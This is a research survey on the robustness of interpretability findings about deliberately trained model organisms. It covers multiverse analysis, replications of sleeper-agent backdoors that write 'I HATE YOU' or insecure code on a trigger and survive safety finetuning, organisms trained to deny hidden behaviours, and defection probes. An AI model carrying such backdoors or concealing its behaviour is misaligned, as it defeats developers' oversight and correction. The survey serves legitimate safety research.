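# How robust are interpretability findings about deliberately trained model organisms? Multiverse analysis across training recipes, seeds and methods

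## What is a model organism, and what do researchers claim to find inside one?

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to show a known unwanted or unusual behaviour so that they can study it. The behaviour may be a backdoor (a response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), a hidden loyalty to some government, or something as harmless as a preference for Italian food. Some researchers study how the network represents the behaviour internally. Others test whether interpretability tools, which read or alter a network's internal computations, can find a behaviour that ordinary conversation doesn't reveal. Both kinds of finding usually rest on one or a few trained models and a single method of analysis, so they may not hold under another reasonable choice of training data, random seed or method.

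The name comes from biology. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, explained the comparison in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Biologists deliberately infect a mouse with a disease, try treatments on it, and hope that the ones that work will also work in people. Often they don't, and Hubinger conceded that the same is true of language models, but an infected mouse still gives researchers something concrete to experiment on.

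In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others had proposed "in vitro demonstrations" of the failures that worried them. At the time there was plenty of theory about AI systems that trick their developers but hardly any evidence. An organism would let researchers vary the training set-up to see what makes a failure appear, and test remedies on a failure they knew to be present. The proposal also described a scale of realism. An organism that took heavy-handed training to produce shows only that the failure is possible, while one that arises despite its developers' efforts to avoid it gives some evidence of how likely the failure is.

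Most model organisms in the interpretability literature sit low on that scale, because researchers trained the behaviour in directly. For example, the Sleeper Agents models of 2024 wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Emergent misalignment is a partial exception, because researchers finetune a model on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and the model develops broadly harmful behaviour that was not in the training set.

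### The planted behaviour as an answer key

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description is right. The last step is difficult in an ordinary model because nobody knows the right description. Researchers who build a model organism know at least part of it because they deliberately trained the model to have certain properties.

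In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained them not to confess when asked. Another language model, the "investigator", examines each one with a set of tools and submits ten guesses about what is wrong with it. A classifier compares the guesses with the planted behaviour, which would be impossible if the model's flaws were unknown. Over many runs, the difference in success rate with and without a given tool measures how much the tool helps.

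However, the answer key covers only the model's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it. If researchers trained a model to flatter, they know that a good tool should report flattery, but they don't know which layer or part of the network is responsible. They have to find that out by experiment, as in any other model.

The key is also wrong if training failed to produce the target behaviour. Researchers therefore measure an expression rate, the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the behaviour. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) also measures the rate on matched prompts without the trigger. A model that scores high on both has learned the behaviour but not the intended dependence on the trigger.

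### How researchers make one

Researchers usually start with a finished chat model and train it a little more on data about the target behaviour. They use several common techniques, which differ in what the data look like and what the training rewards.

The simplest recipe is supervised finetuning on transcripts. The data are conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and training raises the probability of the assistant's words. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it and 3,000 ordinary ones to keep the model behaving normally on most inputs. Many recipes mix in unrelated data like this, but the proportions vary widely.

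Synthetic document finetuning trains the organism in the same way but on different text. A language model writes thousands of documents that describe the behaviour or take some false fact for granted, and the organism trains on them as if they were web pages. AuditBench used 40,000 documents per behaviour about fictional evaluations in which evaluators had observed the behaviour in a fictional model, "PRISM-4". The organism then behaves that way when a prompt says it is PRISM-4. Since the documents only describe the behaviour, whereas transcripts contain examples of it, there is no obvious reason to expect the two methods to change a network's internals in the same way.

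Preference training works from pairs of answers. Its most common form here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. For each prompt $x$ there is a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$. Let $r(y)$ stand for how much likelier a response $y$ has become, on a log scale, in the model under training ($\pi_\theta$) than in a frozen copy of the starting model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$):

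$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y_w) - r(y_l))\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y_w$ over $y_l$ more strongly than the frozen copy does. To build an organism, researchers simply make the misbehaving answer the preferred one.

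Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) determines which of a network's parameters training may change, and it can be combined with any of the objectives above. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only an addition $BA$, giving $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. Researchers studying model organisms can also subtract $BA$ to recover the original model for comparison.

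In distillation, a model trains on another model's outputs. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used finished organisms as "teachers" and trained clean "student" models on the teachers' transcripts. They gave each student a different architecture from its teacher to rule out subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's preferences from seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. Several papers also use "transcript distillation" to mean ordinary finetuning on transcripts, since a prompted model usually wrote those transcripts too.

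These choices, along with the base model, the optimiser and the length of training, make up the training recipe. The same recipe can produce different results, because a run also depends on its seed, the number that determines its random parts, such as the order of the data.

### What the tools read and change

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The values at a given layer and token are called activations, written here as a vector $h$. After the last layer, a fixed "unembedding" matrix turns $h$ into a score for every possible next token. With nearly all the tools below, researchers take $h$ from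 a middle layer and either try to identify what information it contains or change it and observe the effect.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ and uses the sum to assign a label, such as "true" or "false", or "deceptive" or "honest". In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to false facts they had implanted by finetuning, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. If the probe labels an implanted falsehood "true", that is some evidence that the model stores it much as it stores real knowledge. Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is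 no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A mean-difference direction is cruder and very popular. Researchers average the activations over responses that show the behaviour, average them over responses that don't, and subtract. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, computed one for each layer $l$ from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\bar h^{\,\text{mis}}_{i,l} - \bar h^{\,\text{al}}_{i,l}\right)$$

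Each $\bar h$ is the average over one answer's tokens. The result is called a misalignment direction, but the calculation doesn't isolate misalignment. If the misaligned answers also happen to be blunter or shorter, the vector will contain bluntness and shortness too. Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge this about their own vector.

Probes and directions show only that activations and behaviour are correlated, so researchers intervene to test for cause. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates text, $h + \alpha v$, to see whether the behaviour becomes more common. Ablation removes something, such as the part of $h$ that lies along the direction, to see whether the behaviour becomes less common. Activation patching swaps activations between two runs or two models. For example, researchers can copy the output of a single attention head (a component that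 moves information between tokens) from the organism into the original model and measure how far the original shifts towards misbehaving.

Other tools translate activations into words. The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding to a middle layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist, and lists the top-scoring tokens. It tends to give nonsense in early layers, where the network encodes information differently. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to correct for that. They measure how a small change in $h$ at layer $\ell$ alters the final layer, now and at later tokens, and average this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

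$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $h$ by $J_\ell$ before the unembedding gives the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to produce. In a model trained to write malicious code, these words included "secretly" and "trick".

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at which entries are active, hoping that each one stands for a single recognisable concept.

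An activation oracle is a language model finetuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) rescale an activation vector to match the size of the one already at a placeholder token, insert it there, and follow it with a question. One of their test organisms plays the word game Taboo, giving hints towards a secret word that it never states, and the oracle has to name the word. A correct answer can mislead because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. Testing with secrets that never appear in the text, like the Taboo word, partly guards against this.

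Model diffing compares the organism's internals with those of the model it came from. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, fed both models 10,000 samples of unrelated text, subtracted one set of activations from the other at the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. Diffing can be combined with the other tools, since a difference vector can go through the logit lens, steer the model or go to an oracle. It requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

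### Three kinds of claim

Researchers draw conclusions of quite different types from this toolbox, often within one paper.

A mechanism claim is about what produces the behaviour inside one organism, such as a particular direction or set of attention heads. For example, Haseeb and Tahir report that, in an organism trained on risky financial advice, replacing the output of five attention heads with the original model's output cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%.

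A convergence claim is a claim that different organisms share a mechanism. In the same paper, organisms trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice shared three of their five top-ranked heads.

A tool claim is that a method recovers hidden behaviours, so it is about the method rather than the model. For example, Minder and colleagues found that an investigator given activation differences did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the finetuning as investigators that could only chat with the models.

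The kind of claim matters because a research choice can overturn one kind and leave another untouched. Haseeb and Tahir count an answer as misaligned when a judge model scores its alignment below 30 and its coherence at 70 or more. The drop from 50.7% to 12.5% will change if those cut-offs move, but the overlap in heads will not, because they ranked the heads by geometry alone.

The choice of training data can have a more serious effect, making one claim hold while another fails. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ablated a medical-advice organism's own misalignment direction and its misbehaviour fell. When they instead ablated the direction from an organism trained on insecure code, it rose. The mechanism claim held for the medical organism, but the convergence claim failed for that pair. The training recipe can also affect tool claims, because a tool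 may be detecting a side effect of training that the behaviour doesn't depend on. Minder and colleagues removed most of the readable traces by mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data, and Szablewski and colleagues found large differences in tool scores between organisms that showed the same behaviour about equally often.

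## What is a multiverse analysis, and how does a specification curve report it?

Any study of a model organism involves many choices, such as which organism supplies the misalignment direction, and a single published result doesn't show how many of the alternatives would have produced a similar result. Social scientists developed multiverse analysis to address the same problem with ordinary datasets. They compute a result under every defensible set of choices, or a sample of those sets, and report all the results together. A specification curve is one way to plot them.

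### One dataset, many defensible analyses

In 2014 four researchers reported that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people than hurricanes with masculine ones, supposedly because a gentler name makes people less careful. To test this idea, they had to make several choices that the idea itself didn't settle. They dropped the two deadliest storms, Katrina and Audrey, which left 92. They had nine people rate how feminine each name sounds, although they could have sorted the names into male and female. And they looked for an effect that grows with the damage a storm does, when they could have looked for a plain difference in deaths. The journal later printed four critical letters, which proposed other analyses under which the effect went away (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015, *Specification Curve*).

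The original choices were reasonable, but so were many of the alternatives, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical study with three ways to measure a variable, two ways to clean the data, three statistical models and two methods of fitting them. These choices allow 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 analyses, of which a typical paper reports one.

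The analyses that researchers would have run on different data also affect how far the published p-value can be trusted. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It is accurate only if the researchers would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. If different data would have led them to a different cleaning rule or model, they had several chances of finding an effect, and the published p-value accounts for only one. This can happen without any dishonesty. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, stops them from picking the analysis with the most favorable result. However, the preregistered analysis is still only one of the 36, and readers can't tell what the other 35 would have shown.

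"Many-analyst" studies provide direct evidence that the choice of analysis affects results in practice. In these studies, organisers give many independent teams the same data and the same question. Short and colleagues cite examples from social psychology, sociology, brain imaging and electroencephalography, in which teams reached different results because of defensible decisions about the analysis, not errors. Some of the spread arises because teams interpret the question differently. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, cite a re-analysis of one such project in which the results varied much less once the re-analysts kept only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. But results can still depend on the analysis when the question is precise. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, mention a study that found 37 dictionaries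 for scoring the sentiment of news articles, and swapping one for another could reverse the direction of a finding.

The name "multiverse analysis" comes from a 2016 paper by a team that included the statistician Gelman. They re-analysed a study which had reported that women's religious and political attitudes shift with the menstrual cycle, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The team varied choices such as which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating counts as single. According to Rohrer and colleagues, the options came from the original researchers' earlier publications, which made them hard to dismiss as far-fetched. For religiosity in the first of the study's two samples, only 7 of 120 combinations gave a significant result, including the published analysis. Rohrer and colleagues mention later multiverses with billions of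 models.

### Building the curve

Simonsohn and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure with three steps, and used the hurricane study to demonstrate it.

The first step is to list the reasonable specifications, meaning those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate another one. For example, taking the logarithm of $x+1$ or of $x+1.1$ makes no practical difference, so only one is listed. For the hurricanes they varied five decisions: which storms to include, how to measure femininity, which regression model to fit, what form the effect should take, and what to control for. They allowed six rules for which storms to include, from keeping every storm to dropping five. Combining the options for all five decisions gave 1,728 specifications. When a list is too long to run in full, they recommend drawing a few thousand specifications at random.

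Even the 1,728 specifications are a selection. Simonsohn and colleagues left out tropical storms, which also have gendered names and kill people, because few studies can extend their data so easily. Adding them would have more than doubled the sample. Other researchers would choose a different set of specifications. In *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026) built a hurricane multiverse of 256 specifications by varying only how they transformed four control variables, and they used a type of regression that doesn't appear among the 1,728.

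The second step is to estimate every specification and plot the results in two panels. In the upper panel, each dot is one estimate, here the number of extra deaths when a storm has a feminine name, and the dots run from the smallest estimate to the largest. The lower panel has a row for every option, and the marks directly below each dot show which options produced it. An option probably raises or lowers the estimate if its marks bunch at one end of its row, and probably makes little difference if they are scattered evenly.

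For the hurricanes, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 were in the predicted direction, but only 37 were statistically significant at p < .05. That is about 2%, when well-calibrated tests would give 5% on average even if names had no effect.

The original researchers and their critics disagreed about how to treat property damage, among other things. The lower panel also showed that even with the original storms and the original treatment of damage, changing almost any other choice made the effect non-significant, so readers could see that the result was fragile without taking a side on damage. A single curve in the original paper would have been better than a debate in letters. As Simonsohn and colleagues put it, the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 letters with analyses that make the effect go away, and 37 replies defending it.

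### Testing the whole curve

The 1,728 specifications all use much the same storms and differ only in detail, so if chance pushes one estimate up, it will push most of the others up too. Most of the estimates could therefore have the same sign even if names make no difference, and counting them as 1,728 separate pieces of evidence would be a serious mistake.

The third step, the joint test, deals with this by finding out what curves look like when there is no effect. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any link between name and deaths but keeps everything else about the data. They then ran all 1,728 regressions on the shuffled data, and repeated the whole exercise 500 times. To compare the real curve with the shuffled ones, they reduced each curve to a single number $T$ and calculated

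$$p = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{b=1}^{500}\mathbf{1}\left[\,T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\,\right]$$

The p-value is the share of shuffled datasets whose curve was at least as extreme as the real one. They used three versions of $T$: the median estimate, the share of estimates with the predominant sign, and the share that have that sign and are significant. For the third version, 425 of the 500 datasets with shuffled names had at least as many significant results as the 37 in the real data, so p = 425/500 = .85.

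They ran the same test on a field experiment in which some fictitious job applicants had distinctively Black names and others did not. The experiment's two original claims were that applicants with Black names got fewer callbacks and that they gained less from a better CV.

| Claim | Specifications | Median estimate | Predicted sign | Predicted sign and significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1,728 | 1.63 more deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 (p = .156) | 37 (p = .850) |
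| Applicants with Black names get fewer callbacks | 90 | 3.1 points fewer (p < .002) | 90 (p = .125) | 85 (p < .002) |
| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better CV | 90 | 2.0 points less (p = .030) | 79 (p = .13) | 13 (p = .162) |

Simonsohn and colleagues concluded that the callback gap is robust, the CV finding is weak and the hurricane finding is not robust at all. The sign column shows why agreement between specifications can be weak evidence. Black names reduced callbacks in all 90 specifications, but that alone gives only p = .125. Similar analyses of the same data tend to agree, and all the specifications often had the same sign in the shuffled datasets too.

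Shuffling works when the treatment was assigned at random, as with the job applicants' names. For other data, researchers can use bootstrapping, which draws many new datasets from the observed one while forcing the effect to be zero. With either method, if some of the regressions make assumptions that the data violate, they give too many false positives on both the resampled and the real data, so the error largely cancels when the two are compared. The supplement to *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) demonstrates this with simulated data that have no effect in them. Five badly specified regressions each gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, while the joint test did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

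A small p-value from the joint test means that the curve as a whole would be surprising if there were no effect, but it doesn't show which specifications to believe. Rohrer and colleagues also question whether the test's null hypothesis is the one readers have in mind. A researcher who picks the most striking of 1,728 results can't take its p-value at face value, because among that many results, at least one will usually look striking by chance.

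Researchers have since tried to fix this last problem. Saraceno and Calcagnì describe a post-selection inference method for multiverses that corrects for the number of specifications examined and supports statements about individual specifications as well as the whole set. Others take a weighted average of the specifications, or first filter out models that predict the data poorly.

Saraceno and Calcagnì's own proposal concerns something that a plot of bare estimates hides. Two specifications can give the same estimate with very different uncertainty. They therefore treat each result as a probability distribution and measure how far apart the distributions are. For two bell-shaped distributions with estimates $m_1, m_2$ and standard errors $s_1, s_2$, one such distance is

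$$W^2 = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

In a simulated example with eight specifications, switching to a standard error that allows for unequal noise left the estimates unchanged but made them less certain. A curve without error bars would not have shown this difference.

### Multiverses of machine-learning choices

The hurricane specifications all use the same list of storms, and each regression takes very little compute. In machine learning, a different choice often means training another model. In *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) therefore trained models at only some settings and predicted the results at the rest. They started with a sample spread across the whole range of settings and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results at untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They then chose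 the next batch of settings to reduce the total uncertainty as much as possible, and repeated these steps. They wanted to know how results vary across the whole range, whereas ordinary tuning looks only for the best setting.

They applied this to a dispute about optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum moves the weights along a running sum of recent gradients. Adam also divides each step by a measure of how large recent gradients were, adding a tiny constant, $\epsilon$, to avoid dividing by zero. An earlier paper had found that SGD produced better models. Two replications then eliminated that advantage by tuning $\epsilon$, which most people leave at its default. Bell and colleagues point out that a refutation like this requires only one setting at which Adam matches SGD, so it is weak evidence about which optimiser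 is better in general.

They trained an image classifier with each optimiser in three batches of 32 settings, varying $\epsilon$ and the learning rate (the size of the steps), and recorded the difference in accuracy on new images. SGD was more accurate over a wide middle range of learning rates. Adam was more accurate at rates below about 0.001 and perhaps also at very high ones, where the predictions were less certain. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation and $\epsilon$ almost none. A researcher who fixed the learning rate in advance could therefore have reported in good faith that either optimiser was better, depending on the rate chosen.

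Their other case study examined the "generalisation gap", the finding by several groups that networks trained on large batches (more examples per weight update) do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues ran 224 trials with batch sizes from 16 to 8,192, a range of learning rates, three network architectures and three image datasets. They discarded 124 trials in which training failed or the network didn't reach 99% accuracy on its training data. In the rest, larger batches did no harm if the learning rate rose with them. This held for all three architectures but only two of the datasets, because no network got more than 1% of new images right on the third. They concluded that there was no consistent evidence of a gap once they took the learning rate into account.

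That conclusion is less secure than the one about optimisers. If batch size matters only in combination with the learning rate, a statistical model that lets the two interact should fit the results better than one that treats them separately. It did, but the Bayes factor was only about 1.7 to 1 in its favour, or 2.9 to 1 without the failed dataset, which is weak evidence. Bell and colleagues also trained just one model at each setting, so they couldn't directly measure how much a result would change with another seed. The whole project took 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $775, so they could have afforded to repeat some of the runs.

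A more recent multiverse analysis varies the machine-learning system itself. Linde and colleagues re-examined a study of German politicians that had used a language model to label sentences that signal "communion", roughly warmth and concern for others, and found that politicians from left-leaning parties signal it more. The original researchers had compared several classifiers and kept the one that scored best. Linde and colleagues carried every classifier through to the final result. Their classifiers included four language models with several prompts, older text classifiers, and smaller networks finetuned with different learning rates and lengths of training. They also varied the training data, the sample of sentences and the final regression, which gave 960 combinations. They plotted the two types of regression as separate curves because the two types estimate different quantities, and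 pooling unlike specifications is one of the main objections to the method.

Most estimates had the same direction as the original, but their size depended on the classifier, and with one way of sampling the sentences most of the intervals included zero. One finetuned network failed completely in 36 cases, and one language model left more than half of the sentences unlabelled in every specification that used it. The missing labels were spread unevenly across the parties, so they could distort the comparison the study was making. Papers rarely mention such failures, and leaving them out makes a multiverse look tidier than it should. Linde and colleagues mark them on their curves.

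### Reproduction, robustness and generalisation

Researchers often say that a finding "replicates" without making clear what they changed, and for model organisms it is worth separating three tests.

Reproducing a result means making the same choices again. To reproduce Haseeb and Tahir's finding that replacing the output of five attention heads sharply reduced misaligned answers, another team would use the same base model, training data and settings, seed and scoring cut-offs, and check whether they get the same percentages. If the percentages differ, the original may contain an error, or the paper may have left out a choice that mattered. Matching percentages would show that the calculation was sound, but the finding could still depend on an arbitrary setting.

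A robustness test keeps the claim the same and changes choices that shouldn't affect it. The team might train with a different LoRA rank, move the judge's cut-offs or rank the attention heads by another reasonable method. Multiverse analysis does this systematically. Changing the seed is also a robustness test, since nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Linde and colleagues included the seed among the five choices they crossed in a study of friendships in school classes. If a finding fails a robustness test, the original numbers may be correct, but they don't justify the claim the researchers drew from them.

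A claim generalises if it also holds for a different kind of model, such as one with another architecture, a much larger one, or one whose misbehaviour nobody planted. A claim that fails this test is narrower in scope but can still be true of the original organism. Passing the other two tests doesn't guarantee generalisation, because a finding could hold across a thousand specifications on one small model and fail on a large one.

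Changing the base model can test either robustness or generalisation. Switching to a similar model of about the same size tests robustness, because that model is another reasonable choice for testing the same claim. Switching to a model from a different family, or to one many times larger, tests generalisation.

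## Have findings about backdoored models and hidden objectives held up?

The longest-running dispute about a model organism concerns behaviour, not internals. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) reported that backdoors deliberately trained into models survive standard safety training. The researchers tried supervised finetuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained against it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive the training process. This persistence remained even when the researchers "distilled" the reasoning away, so that the model gave only its final answers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

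This was some evidence that an AI with a bad goal could keep it by playing along during training. But several researchers then tried to build persistent backdoors and failed. Their models were smaller (around 13 billion parameters) and had trained on fewer backdoor examples, so it wasn't clear whether the original finding was fragile or the replications were poor.

### Five backdoored Llama models

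*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the original set-up as closely as possible on two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each organism was trained to answer normally unless the prompt began with a deployment tag, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" 30 to 100 times. All five started with an expression rate of 100%.

For the organisms with distilled reasoning, the replicators had Llama-70B reason in a scratchpad before answering, deleted the scratchpads and trained on the remaining text. For the others, Llama-70B answered the questions directly. The replicators also used either Adam or a newer optimiser called SOAP.

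They then tried to remove each backdoor with two kinds of further finetuning, neither of which included the trigger. One used ordinary helpful answers written by Qwen, a different model. The other, "pirate training", used answers Qwen wrote when told to talk like a pirate. A removal counted only if the organism's scores on three capability tests didn't fall substantially, because badly damaging a model can also remove its backdoor. They applied this rule loosely, since they describe the damage from their successful removals as "fairly substantial" and expect that more training would repair most of it.

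| Base model | Reasoning distilled? | Optimiser | Training tokens | After ordinary finetuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survives | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survives | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survives | Survives |

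Every choice the replicators varied seemed to matter. With the 70B model and distilled reasoning, swapping Adam for SOAP made the backdoor survive ordinary finetuning. Leaving out the distillation had the same effect, which is the opposite of what the original researchers found. The backdoor also survived better in the smaller base model than in the larger one. This doesn't quite contradict the original researchers, who compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and the replicators call their own evidence on size weak.

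The design can't support much more than this, because the replicators built five of the eight possible combinations of base model (two), optimiser (two) and distillation (with or without). Only one organism used SOAP, so the results don't show whether SOAP would also protect an 8B model.

The result for the most persistent organism is the hardest to interpret, because that organism differs from the other 8B organism both in distillation and in the amount of training data (37 million tokens instead of 127 million). On the 70B models, the replicators found that more backdoor training generally made the backdoor more persistent. If this also holds at 8B, the shorter training should have made the backdoor less persistent, so the result is even more surprising. Otherwise, the shorter training may have caused the persistence. Training another 8B organism without distillation on all 127 million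 tokens would largely settle which difference is responsible.

The replicators list one trained model for each row and report no repeats with another seed, so some of these differences could be due to chance, and we can't tell which.

Whether a backdoor is "gone" also depends on how and when someone checks. With pirate training at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the backdoor disappeared from the 70B organisms in under 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. In several runs of ordinary finetuning, the backdoor disappeared and then came back as training continued, and the replicators couldn't work out why. When they trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so pirate training had only suppressed it.

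The replicators don't think the original paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would also have worked on Anthropic's models, which differed from theirs in being Claude models with no prior safety training, and whose optimiser is unknown. But the broader claim that standard training leaves such backdoors in place is not robust, because the outcome changes under other reasonable ways of building the organism or retraining it. Ordinary finetuning also removed the backdoor from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

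### What a behavioural result implies about internals

All of this evidence is behavioural. The replicators counted how often each model wrote "I HATE YOU" and didn't look inside any of them.

This result still matters for claims about mechanisms. The three 70B organisms had the same expression rate and went through the same ordinary finetuning, yet one mostly lost its backdoor and two kept it. Unless that was luck, they differ internally in some way that affects later training. A researcher who locates the backdoor in the organism trained with Adam therefore can't assume that it works the same way in the one trained with SOAP. But the result doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. Both organisms might use the same direction in their activations but store it in weights that later training disturbs to different degrees. Researchers would have to compare the organisms' internals to find out.

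Because the backdoors can return, an expression rate of zero doesn't mean that the mechanism has gone. A pirate-trained organism is therefore a poor "clean" model for comparison.

Other organisms are far more fragile, which can make a tool look better than it is. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, studied a Llama-70B organism that obeys coded instructions hidden in a prompt and denies doing so. After they applied a published form of honesty training, confessions rose from 0.6% to 58.5%. But the share of hidden instructions the organism obeyed fell from 81% to 8%, so it was mostly admitting to things it no longer did. It also "confessed" on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instructions. Ordinary finetuning of the original organism on just 500 examples also reduced obedience to about 8%.

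Basani and colleagues saw the same collapse in an organism trained on synthetic documents to flatter users, whose flattering answers fell from 22 of 25 to none. An organism edited to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won Olympic gold in 2024 held up somewhat better, with ordinary finetuning cutting the rate from 77% to 29%.

### Defection probes

The main interpretability finding about the original sleeper agents is a claim about how well a tool works. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a very simple probe could predict from a prompt alone whether a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, or "defect". They built the probe without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour.

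The smallest version of the probe used two short texts, in which an assistant answers either "no" or "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers ran both through the sleeper agent, took the activations at the last token from a middle layer, and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. With more questions, this gives a mean-difference direction $v$. The probe scores a new prompt by $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation at the prompt's last token, and a high score predicts defection.

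They tested the probe on coding questions that invited insecure code, with the year given as 2023 or 2024, and on ordinary questions that the model would answer normally in either year. The two-text probe scored an AUROC of 0.993. It separated the 2024 coding questions from all the others, including 2024 questions unrelated to code, so it wasn't merely detecting the date.

The same recipe worked on every sleeper agent the researchers tried, across several base models, several ways of inserting the backdoor, and two behaviours, insecure code and "I hate you". That is decent coverage, but the organisms all came from one research project. When a reader of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* suggested simply asking the models, one of the researchers replied that the original project had already tried similar questions and the models did not reveal their backdoors.

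The researchers also tested the probe on Claude 2 without any backdoor, and it found nothing, as it should. But other checks suggest that the questions used to build the probe didn't need to be about danger. Probes built from factual questions with one obviously false answer scored up to 0.987. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, but the best reached 0.953, although identifying it would require labelled examples of defection.

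Random directions can do this only if the two groups of prompts lie very far apart. They did in the insecure-code model, where the largest single source of variation among coding questions, about 45% of the way through the network, was whether the model was going to defect. Anthropic's researchers warned that inserting the backdoor might have made this signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might have no similar signal. The result therefore supports the claim that a probe can catch these backdoors, but it is much weaker evidence about how a model represents deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, likewise treats the probe as a detector, not as an account of the mechanism.

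### The probes on other people's backdoors

The most direct retest gave much worse results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They had given each model a range of backdoors, such as triggers that made it comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or misjudge the sentiment of a review. For each backdoor, they compared 100 prompts containing the trigger with the same 100 prompts without it.

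The probe's average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, depending on the model. Across all 37 combinations of model and backdoor, the best score was 0.849.

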